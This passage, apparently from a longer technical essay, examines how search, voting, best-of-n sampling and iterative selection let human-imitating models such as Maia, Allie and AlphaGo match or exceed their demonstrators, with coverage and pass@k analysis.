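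Anderson and colleagues claimed that every Maia plays above its band. In the later *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), Jacob, Wu and colleagues agree that the weakest Maias outplay their demonstrators at low temperature, but find that the 1900 model does so only in bullet chess, where players have almost no time to plan. They report the same shortfall in Go, where models trained to imitate top players have only reached the middle ranks of experts on online servers.

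The exception for bullet chess suggests that the reason is calculation. Strong players calculate several moves ahead, and a network that picks a move without looking ahead cannot fully reproduce the results. The theorems assume a perfect imitator, but a real one loses some strength by imitating imperfectly and regains some by averaging out errors. Weak demonstrators make many errors and calculate little, so the gain outweighs the loss. The loss is larger when the demonstrators are strong, at least until someone adds a search through future moves.

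*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) makes the comparison more directly with a later system called Allie. The model was trained on 91 million human games and given each player's rating, so it could imitate any level on request. Playing as a 2500-rated player against real people of about that rating, it performed at 2136 with ordinary sampling and at 2260 when it always chose its most likely move. Removing errors this way added about 120 points but left the model 240 points below the level it was imitating.

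In the same experiment, Maia performed at 2138 against these very strong opponents, far above its Lichess rating and above its own demonstrators. That estimate may not carry over to ordinary play, because it comes from a narrow group of opponents who knew they were playing a bot and won most of the games. It is therefore uncertain exactly how far Maia 1900 falls short. Allie's result is easier to interpret because it compares two ways of choosing moves from the same model, against opponents of the same level.

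### Voting over a model's own answers

The people whose text trains a language model rarely have skill ratings, but voting is easy to try on the model. A method called self-consistency has the model reason its way to an answer several times and takes the most common answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an early success with PaLM-540B, a large Google model. Voting over 40 samples raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%, and further samples added little.

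The gains level off because the vote converges on the model's most likely answer. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that with unlimited samples, accuracy equals the share of problems on which the right answer is the most probable one. Adding votes only reduces the effect of chance in sampling. The number of samples needed depends on the gap between the right answer and its main rival. If the right answer has a probability of 60% and its main rival 20%, about a dozen samples are enough to put it ahead 95% of the time. If the probabilities are 35% and 30%, it takes about 700.

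If a model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one, voting over more samples makes the right answer less likely to win. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often this happens, using two small models and 64 samples for each of 198 difficult science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Meta's Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

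These results are compatible because voting pushes accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%. For example, a model might give the right answer 25% of the time on two questions, where some wrong answer is more common, and 45% of the time on a third, where no other answer is as common. Single samples would be right 32% of the time on average. A large vote would get the first two questions wrong and the third right, for an average of 33%. Bahuguna counted even small drops as failures and chose questions that these models could barely answer, so voting will do less harm to models that are usually right.

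Agreement between samples was also a poor sign of correctness. On the questions where each model's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Both models often repeated the same wrong answer, like the voters who fell into the trap.

Reasoning at length makes a model's mistakes more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models, each with reasoning mode on and off, which doesn't change the network itself. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on MATH500, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

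In Althoubi's data, a vote over eight samples on MATH500 closed about a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and 100%, whether or not the models reasoned. Reasoning models make fewer mistakes, which roughly offset the effect described above that would make voting help them less. Weighting votes by signs of confidence did not reliably beat a plain count in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test.

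Plain voting also does well against more elaborate methods. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that voting generally outperformed best-of-n and repeated revision on mathematics and science questions, whether or not the models reasoned at length. Voting only counts how often each answer appears, so it cannot favor a wrong answer for being impressive, as a flawed judge can. However, in tests reported in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), the right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of problems.

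Polling different models may help with shared mistakes, as polling different people did for Abreu and colleagues. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025) prove in *Best-of-∞* that a mixture of models cannot beat its best member when the user draws one answer, so the imitation cap applies to mixtures of models as it does to mixtures of people. Voting over many answers can lift a mixture above that cap. On the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, two models that scored 90.0% and 73.0% separately with unlimited votes scored 93.3% together. The AIME has only 30 problems, so adding the weaker model gained one correct answer.

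*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice legal questions to a larger group, of 15 models, with a worse result. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but counting votes could not identify that model.

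## How does tree search make a human-imitating player stronger?

Voting misses strong moves that few people would play, but in a board game a program can judge such a move by playing on to see who wins. Monte Carlo tree search combines this judging with a learned prior. It uses the prior to choose which moves to examine, and gradually shifts towards the moves that turn out well. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, used this search with a prior learned from human games.

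### The search, step by step

The program keeps a tree of positions, with the current position at the root and a branch for each legal move. Each branch stores three numbers: the move's prior probability, $P$; the number of times the search has visited the branch, $N$; and the average result found beyond it, $Q$. A result of +1 means a certain win for the player making the move, −1 a certain loss, and 0 an even game.

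Each simulation starts at the root and follows the branch with the highest score, position after position, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds this position, gets priors for its legal moves from a policy network, and uses the judge to estimate who will win. It then goes back up the path, adding one to the visit count of every branch on it and averaging the new estimate into each $Q$. Silver, Huang and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, give a formula for the score, which for move $a$ comes to

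$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + \frac{c\,\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N(a)}\,P(a)$$

Here $N_{\text{total}}$ counts the visits to all the moves in the position. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second is a bonus proportional to the prior, which shrinks as the search visits the move and slowly grows while it visits others. The constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus. When the simulations run out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Playing the move with the highest $Q$ would be riskier, because a single overoptimistic estimate can give a rarely visited move a high average.

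Suppose a position has only two legal moves. The favourite has a prior of 0.95 and leads to an even game, with a value of 0. The surprise move has a prior of 0.05 and a value of 0.2, which corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. For simplicity, let $c$ be 1, let $Q$ start at 0 for untried moves, and let the judge always return the same estimate for a given move.

| Total visits | Favourite | Surprise move |
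|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 0 |
| 25 | 19 | 6 |
| 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 45 | 55 |
| 1,600 | 188 | 1,412 |

The first 19 visits all go to the favourite. By then its bonus has fallen to 0.207 and the surprise move's bonus has risen to 0.218, so the search tries the surprise move, finds that it is better, and returns to it five times in a row. The two moves have equal visit counts at about 80 visits, and after 1,600 the surprise move has 88% of them. In a real game, the estimates would change as the search went deeper. A surprise move often looks good until the search finds the opponent's best reply. Its average then falls, and the visits go to other moves.

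The prior therefore mostly determines how many simulations run before the search first tries a good move. In this example, a move with prior $p$ gets its first visit after roughly $1/p$ simulations, so a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 gets it after about 10,000. The first visit comes much later if the favourite already looks good. With a value of 0.1 for the favourite instead of 0, it would come after about a million simulations.

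### A compromise between value and habit

This formula began as a hand-designed rule of thumb. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. Let $y$ be any way of dividing the visits among the moves. The search approaches the $y$ that maximises

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a) \;-\; \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P, y), \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

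where $N$ is now the total number of visits and $|A|$ the number of legal moves. The sum is the average value of the moves. The KL divergence measures how far $y$ departs from the prior, so the search maximises value minus a penalty for leaving the prior. The best division of visits is

$$y(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\,P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

with $\alpha$ chosen so that the shares add up to one. For the two-move position at 1,600 visits, $\lambda_N$ is 0.025 and the formula gives the surprise move 88% of the visits, the same as counting them one by one.

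The penalty weakens as the search continues, halving with each fourfold increase in simulations once $N$ is large. The search's choices therefore start close to what people would play and depend more on the judge as it runs longer. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the prior involves a similar trade-off, but it usually uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which gives a slightly different formula.

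The match is only approximate in practice, partly because the values change during a search. Visit counts also lag, since a newly found good move needs many more visits before it becomes the most visited. Grill and colleagues built a version of the search that uses the exact solution instead of the counts. It outperformed the original, especially with few simulations per move.

### From copying moves to AlphaGo

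A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. Before neural networks became good at Go, the strongest programs judged positions largely through rollouts, which are semi-random games played to the end, and reached strong amateur level.

In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Maddison, Huang and colleagues tested how well a network could play by copying people, without search. They trained it on 160,000 games between players of various ranks on KGS, an online Go server, although their abstract describes the games as professional. The network predicted the human move in 55% of positions. By always playing its most likely move, it beat GnuGo, a traditional program, in 97% of games. It won only 11% of games against Pachi, a stronger program that ran 100,000 rollouts before each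 move.

The network also took the player's rank as an input, so it could imitate players of different strengths. Against a fixed opponent, it won 49% of games when imitating a 1 dan player and 68% when imitating a 9 dan player, the highest amateur rank on the server.

Maddison and colleagues then added tree search to their network. The combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games with 100,000 rollouts per move, and in 68% with 10,000. The rollouts followed only simple local patterns, so most of the information they added came from the rules of Go, which determine the winner of a finished game.

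AlphaGo's policy network learned from the same number of KGS games, all by players ranked 6 to 9 dan, and predicted 57.0% of their moves. The DeepMind team also trained a copy through reinforcement learning, by having it play earlier versions of itself and making the moves from games it won more likely. This copy beat the original in more than 80% of games, but the original worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a diverse range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. If so, a network that imitates people would be a better source of candidate moves when something else can evaluate them.

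AlphaGo judged a position by averaging two estimates. One was the result of a rollout, in which a small, fast policy that had also learned from human games played the game to its end. The other came from a value network, which predicts the winner without playing the game out. Silver and colleagues first trained the value network on the human games, but it memorised their results, and its error was almost twice as high on new games as on games it had seen. They solved this by generating over 30 million games of self-play and training it on one position from each. A large part of AlphaGo's judgement therefore came from self-play, so its strength did not come from human data alone.

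### Move 37

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game against Lee was so unusual that professional commentators at first suspected a mistake. DeepMind put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game.

This is an example of search choosing a move from the tail of a human prior. Sampling from that prior would almost never have produced the move, especially at a low temperature. But the search selected it because of simulations that relied on a value network trained through self-play, so the evidence that the move was good did not come from people.

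The odds also describe what a typical strong player would do, rather than the best move any person could find. Reports at the time also gave odds of 1 in 10,000 for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him win it.

### Did AlphaGo need the human games?

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started with random play and played against itself, running a tree search for every move. Training then moved the network's priors towards the search's visit counts and its value estimates towards the results of the games. The improved network made the next round of searches stronger. A quarter of the prior at the root was random noise, so that the search could also try unlikely moves.

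*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) compares AlphaGo Zero with a program that had the same network design but learned from human games on the KGS Go server. The human-trained program was stronger at first, and it remained better at predicting professional moves, matching 54.3% of them compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero. But AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train on DeepMind's hardware.

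It is harder to tell whether starting from human games also held a program back. AlphaGo Master, which learned first from human games and then from self-play, beat top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 after 40 days of training. But Master also used rollouts and hand-designed descriptions of the board, so the human games may not explain the difference. Master does show that a program can start from human games and become superhuman, at least if it then learns from self-play.

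During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human corner sequences, then began to play previously unknown variations more often. It learned surprisingly late about ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. Even with its superhuman training, the network depended heavily on search, which raised its rating from 3,055, when it simply played its most probable move, to 5,185.

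### When the judge also learns from people

Jacob and colleagues ran a cleaner test of what search adds to human data. They used the Maia chess networks, which were trained on Lichess games to predict both the next move and the eventual winner. Without search, the strongest Maia plays much worse than the people it imitates. They added a small tree search of 50 simulations per move, using Maia for both the prior over moves and the evaluations of positions. They did the same in Go with a network trained on about 73,000 professional games.

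The researchers varied $c$, which sets how strongly the program is pulled towards the human prior, and measured how often the program's first choice matched the human move. Each Maia network predicted the moves of players in its own rating band.

| Model | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
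| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

A moderate amount of search made every model better at predicting human moves, but predictions got worse when the pull towards the prior was too weak. The benefit was larger for stronger players, and the best setting gave the judge more influence. This fits the idea that Maia 1900 falls short because it does not calculate ahead.

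The versions with search were also much stronger. In matches of 1,000 games, some settings won more than 90% of games against the same model without search, and still predicted people's moves better than that model did. At least up to a point, a player could become stronger without becoming less humanlike.

Both sides in these matches sampled their moves at a temperature of one, so some of the wins probably came from removing errors that a lower temperature would also have removed. A 90% score corresponds to a difference of almost 400 rating points, which would be more than enough to close Maia 1900's gap. However, the opponents were other versions of the same model, and a gain against them may not carry over fully to games against people.

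Jacob and colleagues also tried Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances, in a version where the players cannot send messages. All players move at once, so ordinary tree search does not work, and they designed a different search with an explicit penalty for departing from the human prior. In games among a mixed pool of programs, where an even share of the points would be about 14%, the imitation model scored 7.9%. Searching without a penalty scored 31.3%, and searching with a small penalty scored 32.9%. The gap between the two searches is modest, but it suggests that a human prior can also help when success depends on what the other players do, because it leads the search to expect them to behave like people.

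### Allie catches up with strong players

Allie, the later chess model that can imitate players of any rating, played against humans. It learned from human games to predict the next move, the eventual winner and how long a person would think. Its predictions of the winner were about as accurate as those based on Stockfish's evaluations, although Allie had the advantage of being given the players' ratings.

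Zhang and colleagues had Allie run more search simulations the longer a person was predicted to think about a move, with an average of 50 per move. In 7,483 Lichess games against 2,412 people, they compared this with running 50 simulations on every move and with no search.

| Version of Allie | Performance against 2500-rated players | Average rating error across all levels |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2136 | 127 |
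| Fixed search | 2318 | 80 |
| Search matched to thinking time | 2528 | 49 |

The rating error is the difference between Allie's performance and the rating of the opponents it was trying to match. Adaptive search added almost 400 points against the strongest group, which brought Allie level with them. Its moves were no less human with search. Both versions that searched matched 55.9% of human moves, compared with 55.7% for the version without search.

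At the bottom of the range, Allie played slightly better than the people it was imitating, performing at 1196 against players rated around 1100. Allie was meant to play evenly with its opponents, so the experiment does not test how strong it could become. A program meant to win would have imitated the highest rating available and searched for longer.

### What does the prior leave out?

If search makes up for calculation that a human-imitating model lacks, search results should help most in predicting the players who calculate best. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tested this with Maia-3, a recent successor to the original Maias. Maia-3 proposes its 16 most likely moves, a conventional engine evaluates each one, and a small added network uses the evaluations to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. The adjusted probabilities are meant to predict the move a person will play, which often isn't the engine's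 favourite.

This raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% on blitz games by players rated above 3000. For players rated 2500 to 2800, the model's probabilities improved by less than 1%. Carlson also trained a version on the same high-rated games without the engine's evaluations. It improved on Maia-3 by only about half a percent, so the extra training data explains little of the gain. The evaluations helped most when Maia-3's first choice had a tactical flaw and the human player avoided it.

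Carlson repeated the experiment in Go, where strong engines arrived later, to check whether top players had simply memorised engine moves. Search results helped predict the moves of professionals from 2014 and 2015, largely before AlphaGo, about as much as those of professionals from 2025. They did not help predict the moves of amateurs.

Matilda is a poor guide to what human data can achieve by itself, because its evaluations come from Stockfish, which is far stronger than any person. But one of its incidental results is that Maia-3's top 16 moves included the move the person played in 99.7% of positions, even for players rated above 3000. The difficulty in predicting elite human play is therefore choosing among the moves Maia-3 already ranks highly.

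### Which programs beat the people they learned from?

AlphaGo and AlphaGo Master clearly surpassed the human players they imitated, but both had help from self-play. Allie matched the strong players it imitated. Jacob and colleagues did not play their programs against people, and Matilda is meant to predict moves rather than win games.

AlphaGo's designers tested versions with different parts removed, which gives some idea of how well it would have played without each one. All the versions ran on a single machine with five seconds per move.

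| Version of AlphaGo | Rating |
|---|---|
| Human-trained policy, no search | 1517 |
| Search, judged by the value network | 2177 |
| Search, judged by rollouts | 2416 |
| Search, judged by both | 2890 |

The version that used only rollouts used no self-play. Its policy and the policy that played its rollouts were both trained on human games, and the rules of Go determined who won each rollout. Adding this search to the policy raised its rating by about 900 points. For comparison, Fan Hui's rating was 2908.

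Silver and colleagues also let us roughly compare these ratings with those of the players in the training data. Crazy Stone, a program that reached 6 dan on KGS, was rated 1929, and one dan is worth about 230 points. That puts the policy without search at around 4 dan, below all of its demonstrators, and the rollout version at around 8 dan, among the stronger ones. The conversion is crude, partly because the programs that earned ranks online may have differed from the versions tested. Still, it suggests that search with a human prior and human-trained rollouts was enough to match the demonstrators, and that the value network trained on self-play took AlphaGo past them.

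A value network trained on human results estimates who will win if people play on. It may therefore undervalue a move whose best follow-up most people would miss, unless the search finds that follow-up. A search of about 50 simulations can find only short follow-ups. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in training, so a program that learned only from people might become stronger than Allie if it searched more.

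The human-trained player that Silver and colleagues built to compare with AlphaGo Zero comes closest to testing this, since its prior and value estimates both came from KGS games. AlphaGo Zero overtook that player within 24 hours but took 36 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. The human-trained player was therefore probably weaker than that version, though it may still have been stronger than the KGS amateurs whose games it was trained on.

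## Does the prior's support limit what selection can find?

A Go search can eventually try any legal move, however rarely people play it, because the human-trained network gives every legal move some probability. Language models work in much the same way. At each step the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token it could write next, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

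$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A language model uses an exponential to compute each token's probability, and an exponential is never zero, so every token has some chance of coming next. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that the model therefore gives a positive probability to every finite text that its generation rules permit. These texts make up the prior's support. Even GPT-2's support includes a correct proof of any theorem whose proof fits within its length limit.

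Sampling settings can exclude some texts. Many programs discard the least likely tokens before sampling each one to avoid gibberish, and a temperature of zero leaves only one possible output. But a user looking for rare answers can change these settings.

Support in this strict sense is of little use, since a program that picks tokens uniformly at random also has full support. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that program would produce any particular 100-token text about once in $10^{470}$ attempts. Training matters because it makes some of the good texts vastly more likely.

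### How many samples does a rare answer take?

The calculation for route E, the rare delivery route, works for any rare answer. Let $p$ be the total probability of all the outputs that would count as a solution. Since $n$ independent draws all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

The first success takes $1/p$ draws on average. As with route E, that many draws give about a 63% chance of at least one success, and a 95% chance takes about three times as many.

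The practical limit is the effective support, the set of outputs likely enough to appear within a feasible number of samples. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, applies the same idea to complete solutions and stresses that the effective support depends on the sampling settings and the budget. Its boundary is gradual. With 10,000 draws, the chance of finding a one-in-10,000 answer is 63%, a one-in-100,000 answer 10%, and a one-in-a-million answer 1%. If all 10,000 draws fail, the user can be fairly confident that the probability of success per draw, $p$, is below 3 in 10,000, but cannot tell whether it is one in a million or practically zero.

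Prices give some idea of how many samples are feasible. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) gives a cost of about $500 for 25,600 long samples from a mid-sized open model, including some training. At that rate, a million samples would cost about $20,000 and a trillion about $20 billion.

Long answers easily fall outside the effective support. If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to each token of a particular 1,000-token solution, its chance of producing that solution is about 1 in 23,000. At 0.98 per token, the chance is about 1 in 600 million. Other wordings of the same solution raise the chance of finding it, but a small drop in probability per token can still make a long solution too unlikely to sample.

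### What do more samples buy?

Quality usually comes in degrees. Suppose the quality of a model's outputs follows a normal distribution, and a perfect judge picks the best of $n$ outputs. Suppose also that 1,000 people have each attempted the same problem once, and that the quality of their attempts follows the same distribution.

| Samples | Average best sample, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of beating the best of 1,000 human attempts |
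|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 99.9% |

The middle column rises slowly because the tail of a normal distribution thins out so fast. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to a million, a factor of 10,000, does not quite double the gain. If quality instead has a fixed maximum, extra samples eventually add nothing. If it has a heavy tail, as city sizes do, the best of a million samples could be many times better than the best of a hundred.

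The last column doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. With $n$ samples and $N$ human attempts from one distribution, and no ties, each of the $n+N$ is equally likely to be the best. The chance that the best one is the model's is therefore

$$\frac{n}{n+N}$$

A model can thus beat a human record even if it is no better than people on any single draw, provided that someone can take enough draws and recognise the best one. A perfect imitator would be roughly as good as people on each draw, since each of its samples is what a random demonstrator would have produced.

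Real records are harder to beat than this suggests. People also select from their own attempts, so $N$ should include the drafts they threw away. And the people who work on a hard problem are rarely typical of those in the training data. If their attempts were on average one standard deviation better than the model's samples, the model would need about 50,000 samples instead of 1,000 to match the best of 1,000 attempts.

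### The coverage principle

All of this depends on how much probability the prior gives to good answers. Chen and colleagues studied how training on prediction affects it. They compare a model $\hat\pi$ with a target $\pi$, such as an expert who answers well. Take a question $x$ and draw an answer $y$ from the target. The model covers that answer at level $N$ if it gives it more than $1/N$ of the target's probability. The coverage profile is the chance of drawing an answer that the model does not cover:

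$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Despite the name, a lower coverage profile is better. Suppose the target is a planner who always chooses route E, and the haulage firm's model gave that route a probability of 0.01. The ratio of the planner's probability to the model's is 100, so the coverage profile is one for every $N$ up to 100 and zero above that.

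Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is sufficient for best-of-n to work when the judge is accurate. If $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most one half, then $2M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ samples bring the average score, on a scale from zero to one, to within $\mathrm{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$ of the target's. For route E, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, the formula gives about 600 samples. The direct calculation gives 300, so the formula overestimates the number needed here, but it also works when the target has many good answers.

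They also prove that coverage is necessary, in the sense that a model without it will fail under some judge. That judge accepts only answers that the model is at most $1/(2n)$ times as likely to give as the target is. Even with $n$ draws, the model then finds an acceptable answer at most half as often as the target does with one draw. Under an easier judge, the model might still succeed with answers unlike the target's.

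Next-token training improves coverage because it heavily penalises omissions. It maximises the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the training text. Suppose people give a certain answer one time in ten, but the model gives it one time in a million. Whenever that answer appears in the data, the model scores $\ln 100{,}000$, or about 11.5, lower than a model with the right frequency. A model with many such gaps cannot have the best score, so training tends to close them.

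A model can also have good coverage when its overall fit is poor. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is unusual, and a training set of 500 answers contains none of that kind. The best-fitting model may give the unusual answer a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence from the true distribution infinite. Yet the model misses only 0.1% of answers. Chen and colleagues show more generally that coverage can improve faster than the usual measures of fit, which tend to get worse as texts get longer.

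The theorem's guarantee applies to answers that people actually gave. If the demonstrators solved a problem one time in ten, a model that covers their answers well will also solve it at a useful rate. If nobody solved it, the theorem does not imply that the model can, and any coverage has to come from generalisation, as it did when small models combined facts that no single expert knew.

A closer fit can even reduce coverage. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a small transformer to find paths through graphs. In 90% of the examples the path followed one rule, in 10% it followed the opposite rule, and the network could not infer which rule applied. Its fit improved throughout training, but its coverage got worse in the second half as it matched the majority more closely and the minority less. This is a concern when selecting for excellent answers, because the people who gave them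 may well have been a minority.

### How coverage grows in practice

In experiments, coverage usually means the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, also called pass@k. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured it with up to 10,000 samples per problem, using models that were small or mid-sized even at the time.

| Model | Problems | One sample | Many samples |
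|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | SWE-bench Lite (real software bugs) | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| All Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 samples) |

The result for software bugs is the most persuasive because the project's own tests decided whether a repair worked, which made the better coverage usable. The best system that made only one attempt, a mixture of two much stronger models, solved 43%. Sampling could also be cheaper. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

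The mathematics result probably overstates what Pythia-160M, a tiny model, could do, because only the final answer counted and many answers in MATH are small whole numbers. Qu warns that large samples will eventually include lucky guesses on tasks like these. A working program is much harder to guess, and the Pythia models failed completely at programming tasks. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little code. The correct programs were in the models' support, but 10,000 samples were far too few to reach them.

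People had already solved all these problems, so the experiments show how much sampling adds to a weak model but don't show whether sampling can go beyond human solutions.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why coverage also grew in a regular way. On a single problem, the chance of having no solution shrinks exponentially with the number of draws. If each draw has a 10% chance of success, the chance of having no solution is 35% after ten draws and 0.003% after a hundred. But the average over many problems shrinks much more slowly. If success rates are spread evenly between zero and one, the average failure rate after $k$ draws is $1/(k+1)$, or 9% after ten draws and 1% after a hundred. The easy problems are soon solved, and most of the remaining failures come from problems with success rates around $1/k$ or lower.

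Schaeffer and colleagues prove that failure follows a power law like this one when the distribution of success rates also follows a power law near zero. When problems with tiny success rates are much rarer, coverage rises faster, as *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) also shows. The same power law appears when people repeatedly try to jailbreak models, that is, to get them to comply with harmful requests they should refuse. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request in the test succeeded within the allowed number of attempts.

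Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that extending the trend from a few samples often gives poor forecasts of pass@k, partly because the hardest problems have little influence on that trend. They got better forecasts by estimating how difficulty varies across problems and spending more of their samples on the hardest ones.

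Any such forecast relies on an assumption about problems that the model has hardly ever solved. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that success counts from $n$ samples per problem generally do not determine coverage beyond $n$, even with unlimited problems. Using data from Brown and colleagues, they calculated how well 16 samples per problem would predict the failure rate at 1,000. The highest possible rate was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and the benchmark. With 64 samples, the range for mathematics narrowed to about 3%. Anyone who claims that a model could solve a hard problem with a million samples should therefore have drawn a large share of those samples.

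### Selecting one step at a time

Sampling whole solutions independently is inefficient because each attempt reuses none of the correct steps from earlier ones. If a checker can identify each correct step, as in the earlier tree-search example, the expected numbers of draws for the steps add instead of multiplying. If a solution needs ten steps and the prior gets each one right one time in 100, a whole solution has a probability of $10^{-20}$, far outside the prior's effective support at any feasible sample budget. Checking each step finds a solution in about 1,000 draws.

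Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, analyze a model that writes zeros and ones at random when the only acceptable output is a string of $D$ zeros. They prove that finding this string takes an average of $2^D D$ calls to the model if only whole strings are checked, and $2D$ if each symbol is checked. For 100 symbols, that is about $10^{32}$ calls against 200. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give a more general version. With a perfect checker, the prior has to cover each next step reasonably well, but not the whole solution.

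A model can cover every step of a solution without covering the solution as a whole. Qu trained small language models on synthetic tasks that required several operations in a row. Some reliably performed each operation on its own but never produced a complete solution during further training.

A perfect step checker must determine whether an unfinished answer can still become a good one. For a text that must have matching brackets, a program can do this by counting brackets, but for most problems it is much harder. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step may not lead to a proof. Tests can check a program one part at a time if someone has already divided the task into the right parts. In Go, a value network estimates who will win an unfinished game, but the estimate can be wrong.

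A finished answer can be easy to check even when it is hard to tell whether an unfinished one can be completed. In the knapsack problem, for example, the task is to choose weights from a list that add up to an exact total. Anyone can check a finished selection by adding it up. A quick way to tell whether a partial selection can still reach the total would also solve the whole problem quickly, but no one has found an efficient method that always works. Botta and colleagues use this problem to prove that generating an answer can be intractable even when checking it is easy.

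Small errors in the checker also compound. Suppose the checker in the ten-step example accepts every right step but also 1% of the wrong ones. Wrong steps are so common that they make up about half of what it accepts, so only about one finished answer in 1,000 has all ten steps right. Finding one takes about half a million draws instead of 1,000, which is still far fewer than $10^{20}$, provided that a final check can recognise the right answer. Both teams also found that letting the program go back and erase recent steps helps.

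### Feeding selected outputs back to the model

Even when no one can judge a partial answer, a user can select the best of several complete answers, put it in the prompt and ask the model to improve it. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary system, does a version of this. The model's probabilities depend on everything in the prompt, so adding a good draft changes the distribution it samples from, even though the network stays the same. An improvement that was very unlikely without the draft may be quite likely with it.

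Suppose again that quality is normally distributed, and that each round draws 100 new versions of the best answer so far. If the new versions were on average as good as that answer, each round would gain 2.5 standard deviations and ten rounds would gain 25, while the best of 1,000 independent samples gains only 3.2. But most changes to a good program make it worse. If the new versions were on average two standard deviations worse than their starting point, with the same spread, each round after the first would gain only about half a standard deviation, and ten rounds would still gain about seven. If they were three standard deviations worse, progress would nearly stop.

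An output seven standard deviations above the original mean would turn up about once in 800 billion independent draws from the original prompt, which is too rare to find in practice. Repeated rounds of selection reach one with only 100 draws per round. An output drawn from a human-trained network can therefore still be extremely unlikely under the original prior.

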